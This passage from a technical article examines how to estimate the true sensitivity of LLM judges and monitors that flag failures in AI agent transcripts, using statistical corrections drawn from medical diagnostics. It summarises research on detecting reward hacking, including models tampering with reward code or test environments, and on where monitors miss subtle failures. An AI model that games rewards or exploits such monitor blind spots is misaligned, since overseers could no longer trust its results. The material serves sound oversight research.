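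*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) reports a real case in which pathologists looked for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach tissue from patients with indigestion, using a DNA test as the reference. They found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 in Mozambique (66.3%). Lunet and colleagues think lighter infections in Mozambique may explain the gap. Among the infections that both tests found, 5.0% were mild in Portugal and 20.6% in Mozambique.

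Those last two figures probably understate the difference, because the pathologists could grade only the infections they had seen. If the infections they missed were also mild, mild infections made up about 9% of the total in Portugal and 47% in Mozambique. A company that estimates its share of subtle failures from a flagged-only benchmark will probably underestimate it for the same reason.

Studies of police officers trained to recognise drug-impaired drivers resemble such a benchmark even more closely. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes one that included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and whose impairment was apparent in a quick second examination. The same review covers a laboratory study in which trained officers were worse at spotting people who had taken a lower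 dose, for every drug given at more than one dose.

Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Likewise, B's 76.2% is correct for the failures that A flagged.

### Reweighting to a new mix

The company can allow for a different mix of failures if it knows how often an evaluator catches each class. It multiplies each class's detection rate, *s*, by that class's share of the failures in the new setting, *w*, and adds up the results:

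expected sensitivity = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃

For a later agent that makes few obvious mistakes, B's sensitivity might be 0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%. The table gives the same calculation for other mixes and judges. The mixes in the second and fourth rows are invented for comparison.

| Setting | Obvious, moderate and subtle failures | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's benchmark | 73.6%, 23.3%, 3.1% | 76.2% | 67.4% | 55.9% |
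| An agent that handles only simple enquiries | 80%, 15%, 5% | 79% | 68% | 55% |
| The company's transcripts | 50%, 30%, 20% | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| A later, more careful agent | 20%, 30%, 50% | 40% | 62% | 76% |

Judge B's detection rates are the same in every row, but its sensitivity ranges from 40% to 79%. B beats C only if the share of obvious failures exceeds the share of moderate ones plus twice the share of subtle ones, so no single ranking of these judges is right for every setting.

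Reweighting can also correct the benchmark score. To learn that its real mix was 50%, 30% and 20%, the company would have to read some transcripts that A did not flag. Weighting B's class rates on the benchmark by that mix would then give the true figure of 61%.

That works on average, but the benchmark contains only 20 subtle failures. B catches 4 of them, so its true rate could plausibly be anything from about 6% to 44%. After reweighting to the company's mix, changing B's verdict on one subtle failure moves its estimated sensitivity by one percentage point, compared with a tenth of a point for an obvious failure. With the later agent's mix, one subtle failure moves the estimate by 2.5 points. The reweighted estimates are 61% for B, give or take about 4 points, and 65% for C, give or take about 5, so even with the right mix, the company couldn't tell which judge was more sensitive.

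If the benchmark had no subtle failures, the company could calculate only a range for B, from 57% if B caught none of the subtle failures that occur in use to 77% if B caught them all.

A larger benchmark would narrow the intervals, but its subtle failures would still be the unusual ones that A caught. Reweighting corrects the balance between classes but not the selection within each class. If B's flags overlapped with A's as much as the class rates allow, reweighting would lower B's score only from 91.5% to 91.4%, even though its true sensitivity would still be 61%.

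Detection rates within a class can also change between settings. *Know Thy Judge* found that small changes, such as in the style of a model's output, could considerably shift the measured performance of commonly used safety judges. A new agent with the same share of subtle failures might therefore be harder to check if it wrote in a different style.

Usher-Smith and colleagues advise medical researchers to describe how severe their cases were and to report accuracy by subgroup. Benchmark makers could do the same by publishing the number of failures and each judge's detection rate in each class. Others could then reweight the scores and see which classes were too small for reweighting.

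### The same detectors on different datasets

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector's results depend on the source of the test items. They converted eleven public datasets on reward hacking to a common format and tested six models as detectors on six of the datasets, with 5,021 items in total. Each detector received the same prompt and gave the probability that the transcript contained a hack. A probability of at least 50% counted as a flag.

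Two of the six datasets, METR's MALT and another called TRACE, contain records of agents using tools over many turns, while the other four do not. One detector became unavailable before it could be tested on MALT. The other five had these accuracies:

| Detector | Four other datasets | MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
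| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

Four of the five detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the agent transcripts than on the other datasets, and their sensitivity fell by 25 to 28 points. The fifth, GPT-5 Nano, went from least accurate on the other datasets to most accurate on MALT and TRACE. Its sensitivity also fell, by 15 points, but it raised far fewer false alarms there. By AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, it ranked third on the agent transcripts.

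Quan and colleagues also varied the form of the transcripts and the detectors' training. Removing the tested model's reasoning from the transcripts raised one small detector's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.98 to 0.95. They conclude that these factors and the data source affect measured performance as much as the choice of detector. Their figures broadly support this. Four detectors did worse on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets, with AUROC falling by 8 to 12 points, while the best and worst of those four differed by only 6.5 points on the other datasets.

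The cause of the gap is less clear. The agent transcripts also differ from the rest in length, in the kinds of hack they contain and in how people produced and checked the labels, so Quan and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. Of the 572 transcripts selected from MALT, they left out the 153 that were longer than 32,000 tokens. If long transcripts are harder to judge, the gap would be wider with these included. The kind of hack clearly affects accuracy. The same four detectors were at least 98% accurate when a model had tampered with the code that computes its reward, but only 54% to 72% accurate when it had interfered with the test environment. The second group had at most 43 items, too few for reliable reweighting.

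### Close comparisons and later models

People also use judges to decide which of two AI systems is better. To show that a judge is suitable, its developers usually have it rank many systems and compare its ranking with one based on human votes. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found in *The Progress Illusion* that this check is much easier than the comparisons the judge will be used for. The systems in the check often differ widely in quality, while a developer typically wants to compare two versions of the same model.

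Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a popular evaluator, τ was 0.87 over all pairs of systems. It was 0.20 over pairs that the evaluator scored less than two points apart, a typical size for a published improvement. Ignoring ties, the evaluator put about 93% of all pairs in the right order, but about 60% of the close pairs. Across the seven evaluators with enough close pairs to analyse, τ ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 over all pairs, and from −0.14 to 0.38 over differences of the size that researchers usually report.

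Some of this drop is unavoidable, since small differences are harder to detect with any noisy measurement. The 2024 human ranking is also least certain for systems of nearly equal quality. But the high overall figure depends on which systems the developers include. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, notes that adding systems of varying quality can inflate the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

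Judges may also get worse as the models they check improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem, using answers from older, weaker models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods did worse on answers from stronger, mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Judges trained on the newer answers generally did better on them than on the older ones, so the drop was not simply because the newer answers were harder to judge. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points.

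A new model can appear to break fewer rules than the old one because the judge misses more of its failures. Suppose the company's new agent fails as often as the old one but has the mix of failures in the last row of the reweighting table. B will then flag 40 of every 100 failures instead of 61. Leaving false alarms aside, the company would see about a third fewer flags and might conclude that the new agent breaks fewer rules. C's flags would fall only from 65 to 62.

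### What a set of egregious failures can show

Some teams deliberately test their judges on severe failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, reduced false alarms from 21 judges. A second model had failed to corroborate 94% of the 140,000 failures that the company's judges reported over six months. The team rewrote many of the rubrics so that judges would report only clear and serious failures, and chose a suitable model for each judge. For 16 of the judges, it also required three to five runs to agree before reporting a failure. On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

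To check that the softer judges still caught serious problems, the team created 570 egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. In one, a student mentions self-harm in an essay, and the AI gives feedback only on the writing. Each of the softer judges caught all of its cases.

The set is good at detecting changes that break a judge. It led the team to reject a student-safety rubric that had passed a reply ignoring a student's distress. It also showed that the original judge for mathematical errors caught only 73.3% of these cases, even though they were obvious.

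The 100% result provides little evidence about less severe failures, as Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped borderline cases, and for most judges they kept a case only if several AI judges also recognised the failure. This makes the set similar to a flagged-only benchmark. The team also required judges in the most critical category to catch all their cases before deployment, so a perfect score was guaranteed for those judges. The smallest sets are weak evidence even about egregious failures. A judge that catches 12 out of 12 could have a true rate as low as 73.5%, compared with 95.4% for one that catches 79 out of 79.

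Requiring several runs to agree probably reduces detection most for less obvious failures. If the runs are independent, five of them will all flag a failure 95% of the time when each has a 99% chance of catching it, but only 8% of the time when each has a 60% chance. That loss would barely show up on a set of egregious failures. If the company softened B's rubric so that it still caught 90% of obvious failures but only 20% of moderate ones and no subtle ones, B's true sensitivity would fall from 61% to 51%, but its score on a set of obvious failures would not change.

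MagicSchool's judges may not have lost much this way, since correct flags on the test cases rose from 24 to 43. But the team checked the earlier and later flags by different methods and did not label the cases without flags, so nobody knows how many failures the judges missed. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this trade-off because analysts have little time to review flags and a separate system moderates conversations as they happen. They say it would be wrong for a system that had to stop harmful content itself.

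### Training and tuning on flagged items

Flagged failures are also convenient training data. Say the company trains a new judge on all 10,000 transcripts, with the 645 confirmed failures labelled as failures and everything else labelled as sound. The 355 failures that A missed then have the wrong label, including 180 of the 200 subtle ones. A model that could recognise the three classes and learned these labels perfectly would assign a 10% probability of failure to a transcript with a subtle failure, 50% to one with a moderate failure and 95% to one with an obvious failure. These are A's detection rates, so the new judge would have learned to predict A's flags.

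The new judge may even do worse than A on subtle failures. If it flags only items it rates as more likely than not to be failures, it will catch none of the subtle ones, although A caught 20. If the company uses those flags as the next round of training data, that data will contain no subtle failures. This suggests that repeated rounds could entrench the gap, but it is an inference from simple arithmetic, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. However, a capable model might generalise beyond its labels and recognise subtle failures from what it learned about obvious ones.

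The company could remove the wrong labels by training only on confirmed failures and on transcripts that a person had judged sound. That would help, but subtle cases would still make up just 3% of the failures the model learned from.

Tuning a threshold requires far fewer examples than training but has the same problem. If the company wanted to catch 75% of failures, B's threshold would already look low enough on the benchmark. B in fact catches 61%, so the company would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

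The best available evidence on training comes from failures selected for being easy to construct rather than for being flagged by a judge. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 153,581 examples, many of them known and easily triggered misbehaviour, to see whether it would get better at detecting less explicit kinds. It improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to the training data, and the improvement did not reliably extend to new strategies.

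Quan and colleagues found more mixed results when they trained a small detector on five of their six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Average AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.90, so training can help with unfamiliar data. AUROC improved in five of the six tests but fell from 0.87 to 0.73 in the other.

Changing the task format caused a larger failure. A detector trained on multiple-choice items reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new multiple-choice items but 0.49 on open-ended responses, about the same as guessing. Before training, the same model had scored 0.78 on the open-ended responses.

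## Correcting the estimate by sampling items the judge did not flag

The company can't correct B's score unless people read some of the transcripts that A passed, because the failures A missed are among them. Before paying anyone to read, it can work out how wrong the benchmark could be.

### Worst-case bounds without new labels

Suppose the company knows that A's sensitivity is 64.5%. A caught 645 failures, so there must be 645/0.645 = 1,000 in all, of which A missed 355. B caught 491.5 of the 645. If B caught none of the missed failures, its true sensitivity would be 49.2%, and if it caught all of them, 84.7%. For any evaluator,

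E[*a*] × score ≤ true sensitivity ≤ E[*a*] × score + (1 − E[*a*])

where E[*a*] is again the curating judge's sensitivity and the score is the evaluator's result on the benchmark.

By the same reasoning, C's true sensitivity lies between 43.5% and 79.0%. The two ranges mostly overlap, so the company can't tell which judge is better. B caught 57 more of the benchmark failures than C, but if A missed more than 57 failures, C could have caught enough of those to overtake B. B would be certain to have caught more failures overall only if A's sensitivity were above about 92%.

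In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive bounds of this kind for a model's accuracy when people have checked only some of its answers. They stress that these bounds are not confidence intervals. The company's bounds would stay 35.5 points wide no matter how large it made the benchmark.

Running B on the 9,100 unflagged transcripts requires only model calls and narrows the range a little. B flags about 265 of them, so it can't have caught more than 265 of the missed failures. Its upper bound therefore falls to 75.6%, just under the 76.2% it scored on the benchmark, and the company would know that the benchmark overstates B's performance without reading another transcript. C flags about 362, more than the 355 missed failures, so its upper bound doesn't change.

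All this depends on knowing A's sensitivity, which the company usually won't know. A figure from another dataset may not apply, because sensitivity changes with the mix of failures. If the company is confident only that A catches at least half of all failures, the lower bound on B's sensitivity drops to 38%. If the company knows nothing about A's sensitivity, every transcript that both A and B passed could be a failure, and B's sensitivity could be as low as 5%. The benchmark can't rule this out, even though it would mean that an implausible 95% of the agent's conversations break policy.

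### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

Doctors have the same gap in their data. Men usually have a prostate biopsy only if a blood test result is above some threshold, so doctors know little about cancer in men below it. A study that uses only the men who had biopsies will overstate the blood test's sensitivity, an error called verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

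In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 (67%) | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The Begg–Greenes method takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients with each scan result and applies it to all patients with that result. This gives an estimated 117 cancers, of which the scan detected 67, so sensitivity falls to 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

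The correction can also be large on real data. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the method lowered a test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely changed its estimated specificity.

The method assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are like those who didn't. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The assumption would fail if doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because they looked ill. The cancer rate among the other 360 would then be lower than the 12.5% in the table, and the correction would overshoot.

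Precision needs no such correction if the test result alone decides who gets the definitive test, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains.

The company is worse off than these doctors when estimating sensitivity, though, because its reviewers read none of the transcripts that A passed, so the method would require dividing zero by zero.

In a British prostate screening study, only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three tests had a biopsy. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men from the study who each had a blood test and two kinds of scan. The study offered a biopsy to any man with at least one positive result. The one man who had a biopsy after three negative results did so because software had marked a lesion on his scan. The Begg–Greenes formula gives the other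 220 men the same rate of cancer as that man, so it must estimate either no cancers among them or 220. The correction hardly changed the sensitivities, as one would expect if his biopsy was clear. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to give the definitive test to a random share of the people who test negative.

They also show how to handle several tests at once, by grouping people according to their combination of results. The company would need this to correct the estimate for B, since the original method corrects the estimate only for the test that decided who was verified, which here is A.

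### Drawing and weighting the sample

For the company, the procedure goes like this:

1. List all 9,100 transcripts that A passed, and decide each one's chance of selection before anybody reads any of them. Here every transcript has a chance of one in ten.
2. Draw the sample with a random number generator, which gives 910 transcripts.
3. Mix them with some of the flagged transcripts, and hide A's verdict, score and justification from the reviewers. People who know that a judge passed a transcript may read it less carefully.
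4. Run B and C on the failures that the reviewers find.
5. Give each failure a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Reviewers read every flagged transcript, so those failures have a weight of 1. A failure from the sample has a weight of 10, because it stands for itself and nine others that nobody read.

The estimated sensitivity is the total weight of the failures an evaluator flags, divided by the total weight of all the failures found. On average the company would get these results:

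| Source | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures | B flags | C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 645 | 1 | 645 | 491.5 | 434.5 |
| Sample of unflagged transcripts | 35.5 | 10 | 355 | 118.5 | 215.5 |
| Total | 680.5 | | 1,000 | 610 (61%) | 650 (65%) |

Both estimates return to their true values, and C is ahead. This correction is inverse-probability weighting. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* compares it with the Begg–Greenes method as a correction for the same bias. The two methods agree here because scaling 910 transcripts up to 9,100 is the same as giving each a weight of 10. Weighting is easier to use when some transcripts are more likely to be drawn than others. Gun's study of company filings used weights to estimate how many thresholds four systems had all missed.

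The weights correct for which transcripts the reviewers read, but not for the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the reviewers recognise every obvious failure, 90% of the moderate ones and 60% of the subtle ones, whether or not A flagged them. The estimates would then be 65.4% for B and 65.6% for C. The gap nearly disappears because C's advantage is in the subtle failures, which the reviewers often miss too.

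False alarms by the reviewers lower the estimates. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the sound transcripts in the sample as failures, they add about nine false failures, each with a weight of 10, and the estimates fall to 56% for B and 60% for C. A second reviewer could easily check every apparent failure in the sample, since there would be only about 44.

### How precise the estimates are

The sample takes 303 hours to read, about as long as all of A's flags took, and its estimates are still imprecise. Reviewers read every flagged transcript, so the flagged failures add no sampling error. All of it comes from the 36 or so failures in the sample. If π is the chance of selection, *R* the evaluator's sensitivity and *T* the total number of failures, then

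standard error ≈ √[ ((1 − π)/π) × Σ(*y* − *R*)² ] / *T*

The sum runs over all missed failures, and *y* is 1 if the evaluator flags the failure and 0 if it doesn't. For B, the sum is 118.5 × 0.39² + 236.5 × 0.61², or 106. Multiplying by 9, taking the square root and dividing by 1,000 gives 3.1 percentage points.

The same formula works for the gap between judges B and C. In that case, *y* is 1 if only C flags the failure, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise, and *R* is the true gap of 0.04.

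| Quantity | Average estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's sensitivity | 61% | 3.1 points | 55% to 67% |
| C's sensitivity | 65% | 2.8 points | 60% to 70% |
| C's lead over B | 4 points | 4.0 points | −4 to 12 points |

So the sample removes the bias but is too small to separate B from C. The company would have to read about 2,700 unflagged transcripts, which would take more than 900 hours, to have even a 50% chance that the interval for the difference between B and C excludes zero. For an 80% chance, it would have to read about 4,300.

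A much smaller sample would be close to useless. With 91 transcripts instead of 910, the reviewers would find three or four missed failures on average, but they could easily find two or six. They would estimate A's sensitivity at 76% if they found two and 52% if they found six.

Cronin and Vickers found that published medical studies have this problem. In their invented example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. One real study of a self-collected swab for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no woman in it had a negative swab and a positive result on the definitive test. If one woman had, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

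They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected AUROC was right on average, but it was only about as precise as one from 100 fully tested patients, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Testing more patients didn't help if few of the extra ones were missed cases. When 60% had the definitive test but almost none of those were missed cases, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

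### Choosing which transcripts to read

Random sampling is inefficient because only 3.9% of the unflagged transcripts contain a failure, so the reviewers spend about 290 of their 303 hours reading sound ones. Reading only the failures would be ideal, but the company would have to know which transcripts contain them, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out. It can, however, guess from the verdicts of other judges.

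If the company only wants to know whether B or C catches more failures, it can ignore every transcript on which they agree, because a failure that both catch or both miss doesn't change the gap between them. Suppose, as before, that B and C err independently on failures of the same kind, and on sound transcripts of the same kind. They then disagree on about 418 of the 9,100 unflagged transcripts. Reading them takes 139 hours and shows that C alone caught 142 failures and B alone caught 45. C therefore caught 97 more of the unflagged failures than B did. It caught 57 fewer on the benchmark, so it leads by 40 overall.

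This comparison has no sampling error, because people have read every transcript that could affect it. It takes less than half as long as the random sample, which couldn't settle the question. But it applies only to these 10,000 transcripts. Another month's failures would differ by chance, and with 1,000 failures the gap has a standard error of about 2 points even if people read every transcript.

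To estimate the two sensitivities as well, the company needs the total number of failures, including those that A, B and C all missed. It can divide the transcripts that A did not flag into groups, or strata, and sample each at its own rate. For example, it could read all 522 that B or C flags and a random 388 of the 8,578 that neither flags.

Another judge's verdicts could also guide the sampling. Judge D catches about 280 of the 355 failures that A misses. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound transcripts that A passed, it raises 717 flags in all. The company could then read half of the transcripts D flagged and a smaller fraction of those both judges passed, or all of the transcripts D flagged and a very small fraction of those both judges passed. All four designs below use 910 labels.

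| Unflagged transcripts that people read | Missed failures found | Standard error for B | Standard error for C | Standard error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 at random | 36 | 3.1 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| All 522 that B or C flags, 388 others | 265 | 2.7 points | 2.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 360 that D flags, 550 others | 145 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| All 717 that D flags, 193 others | 281 | 3.0 points | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |

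The second design establishes the ranking but barely improves the estimates of the individual sensitivities, because the estimated total depends on the roughly four failures found among the 388 others. The third design is best for measuring B or C alone.

The design in the last row finds the most failures but is hardly more precise than the random sample, because each transcript that D passed has a weight of 43. The reviewers will find about two failures among them, and each one more or fewer changes the estimated total by 43.

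Pinterest uses this kind of oversampling to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from a model that predicts violations, γ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, and ε is a small constant. A language model labels the sample, people check some of its labels, and each post gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection.

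With γ at 1, samples for three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, sampling with γ at 1 instead of by views alone made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but at 4 the interval was almost three times as wide as at 1, for the same reason as in the last row of the table. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

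The estimate can be unbiased even if the score is inaccurate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much worse, the intervals widened by 63%, but the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%.

Splitting the labels equally between strata can give a worse estimate than not stratifying at all. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by how confident the model was, then simulated estimating its accuracy from 200 human labels. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers of labels from each group, 2.5 points with numbers proportional to group size, and about 2.8 points with a plain random sample. Most answers fell into one or two groups, so the equal split used too many labels on the small ones.

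### Letting a model label the rest

Several recent methods combine a model's labels on all the items with human labels on a few. Most of them estimate how common failures are, or equivalently how often a tested model is right. This differs from a judge's sensitivity, although the company needs the number of missed failures to calculate sensitivity.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's count using a random sample reviewed by humans. In the example, D flags 717 of the 9,100 transcripts that the judge did not flag. In a sample of 910 of these, D flags about 72 and the reviewers find about 36 failures, so D overcounts by about 36. Scaled up to all 9,100 before rounding, the overcount is 362. Subtracting it from 717 gives the correct count of 355.

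The result is right on average however bad D is, but it isn't necessarily more precise. For the number of missed failures, the human labels alone give a standard error of 55, while the correction with D's labels gives 67, because D's many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's labels by a factor that reflects how useful they are. With the best factor here, about 0.38, the standard error drops to 47, a gain that would otherwise take about 300 more human labels. The company would have to estimate that factor from the same small sample, and Choi and colleagues cite work showing that this can add considerable uncertainty when labels are few.

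To correct B's sensitivity this way, the company would also need to estimate how many missed failures B flags. Both estimates rely on the human sample being random. The flagged-only benchmark couldn't replace that sample, because D's errors on transcripts that A flagged differ from its errors on the rest.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also estimates prevalence, by solving for it from the judge's error rates. Written for failures, its formula is

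share of failures = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Judge A flags 9% of the company's transcripts. Its sensitivity is 64.5% and its false-alarm rate is 2.8%, so the formula gives the correct failure rate of 10%. The error rates come from a calibration set of items that both a human and the judge have labeled. The failure rate in that set may differ from the rate in the target population. In the paper's simulations, this correction stays unbiased when the rates differ, but prediction-powered inference does not.

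The correction assumes that the judge catches the same share of failures in both sets, and a flagged-only benchmark violates that assumption. Suppose the company uses B to estimate how often its agent fails, and B flags 8.5% of the transcripts. With B's benchmark sensitivity of 76.2% instead of the true 61%, the formula gives a failure rate of 7.9%, about a fifth below the true rate. The paper proposes correcting each group of items separately when the judge's accuracy varies with something like length, but that would help only if the calibration set contained typical failures from each group.

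Even with a good calibration set, the method often saves no human labels. At a failure rate of 10%, the paper's condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both before the corrected estimate beats simple human labelling. Judge A falls well short, and its corrected estimate would have a variance about 39% higher than an estimate from people labelling the same number of random transcripts. None of the seven judges the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, was accurate enough, but a judge on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, was.

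Choi and colleagues found much the same with eight models that checked each other's exam answers. Calibrating a judge took fewer human labels than direct human checking in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none of 56 on a benchmark with images. They did not count the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate on, so the true number may be lower than 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right most of the time, so a judge could score well by marking nearly every answer correct.

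Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together. They choose the values that make the observed human and judge labels most likely, but restrict the judge's two rates to ranges calculated from the human-labelled items, so that a few odd labels can't pull the estimate far off. They again mainly aim to estimate the failure rate, and the judge's rates are a by-product.

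On real data, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues also divided the items by the judge's confidence. If the limits exclude the true rates, however, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate more than an equal error in sensitivity. At a failure rate of 10%, it biases the estimate nine times as much. A company that took its limits from a benchmark of only flagged items and from the rejected flags would get both rates wrong.

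*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's reliability, measured as the correlation between its scores and human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets of items and calculates how closely the judge's scores agree with other models' scores on each. People then score only the subset where that agreement is closest to the figure for the full collection.

Across 75 combinations of judge and task, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and needed 32.5% fewer human scores to reach the same error. The gain in any one use is small, since Metric Match had a smaller error than a random subset in only 53.8% of individual trials. With 50 human scores, the largest number tested, it had the smaller error in fewer than half the trials on two of the four correlation measures.

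Metric Match assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues think this assumption fails on the tasks where their method did worse than random selection. The assumption is risky for finding failures the judge missed, because if every model passes the same bad transcripts, they look like perfect agreement and nothing in the method favors selecting them. Even without this problem, a subset of 50 unflagged transcripts from the company would contain about two failures, too few for a reliable estimate.

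### Items with no chance of selection

Inverse-probability weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being drawn, because their weight would be one divided by zero. Suppose the company excludes its longest unflagged transcripts from the sample because they take too long to read, and those transcripts contain half of the 180 subtle failures that A missed. The estimates would settle at 65.1% for B and 65.5% for C. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals around these wrong figures, and nothing in the data would show that anything was missing.

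Such exclusions are easy to make by accident. A search may skip transcripts in a language no reviewer speaks, or a sampling tool may drop items without a score. Pinterest gives unscored posts a typical score so that they can still be selected, and the constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero.

In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had experts review 40 of the 380 multiple-choice questions in a bioengineering benchmark. The 40 were selected only from the questions that models most often got right or most often got wrong. The experts didn't know which group a question came from, which is good practice, and they marked 21 for revision or removal. With this selection, that rate is weak evidence about the other 340 questions, and the 359 left in the benchmark may include more faulty ones.

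The problem is less serious if every transcript had some chance of being selected but nobody recorded that chance, for example when reviewers picked whatever looked interesting. The company would then have to estimate each transcript's chance of selection with a model. Seaman, White and colleagues warn in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (2012) that a poor model can cause serious bias when much of the data is missing. They also describe "doubly robust" methods, which add a second model to predict the missing labels and give the right answer if either model is correct. It would be far easier for the company to record the chances when it draws the sample.

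A team that can't sample some group at all can still use worst-case bounds for that group. Suppose the long transcripts can't be sampled but hold at most 90 failures. Adding 90 failures to the 910 in the estimate gives B a sensitivity of 59.2% if it missed all 90 and 68.2% if it caught all 90, before allowing for sampling error. This range is wide, but it includes the true 61%.

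## Using several judges and estimating the failures none of them found

Reading unflagged transcripts at random is slow because few of them contain a failure. The company could instead run more judges over all 10,000 transcripts and have people review every transcript that at least one judge flags, a method called pooling. A failure then stays out of the benchmark only if every judge misses it.

The table shows what the company would find by adding B, C or both to A, if the judges again err independently on transcripts of the same kind.

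| Judges in the pool | Failures found | Subtle failures found | Transcripts to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 645 | 20 | 900 |
| A and B | 764 | 56 | 1,165 |
| A and C | 861 | 128 | 1,262 |
| A, B and C | 906 | 142 | 1,422 |

Adding B yields about 119 more failures for 88 more hours of review, and adding C yields about 216 for 121 hours. C is only four points more sensitive than B overall, but it catches far more of what A missed. With *a* and *b* as the two judges' chances of flagging a given failure, the second judge adds this share of all failures:

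E[*b*](1 − E[*a*]) − Cov(*a*, *b*)

So the covariance that inflates a judge's score on A's benchmark also reduces what that judge adds to A's pool.

A stronger judge can therefore add fewer failures than a weaker one. Suppose A's developer releases a new version that catches 98% of the obvious failures, 60% of the moderate ones and 15% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 70%, five points above C's, but it adds only about 142 failures to those A catches. If it catches everything that A catches, it adds 55.

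Real data support this only in part. In the study where Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 looked for planted errors, one review from each model found more than two reviews from Claude. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews from GPT-5.4, the better reviewer. On the 29 items where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment can't show how much adding GPT-5.4 to Claude helps because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer and how much because it is a different model.

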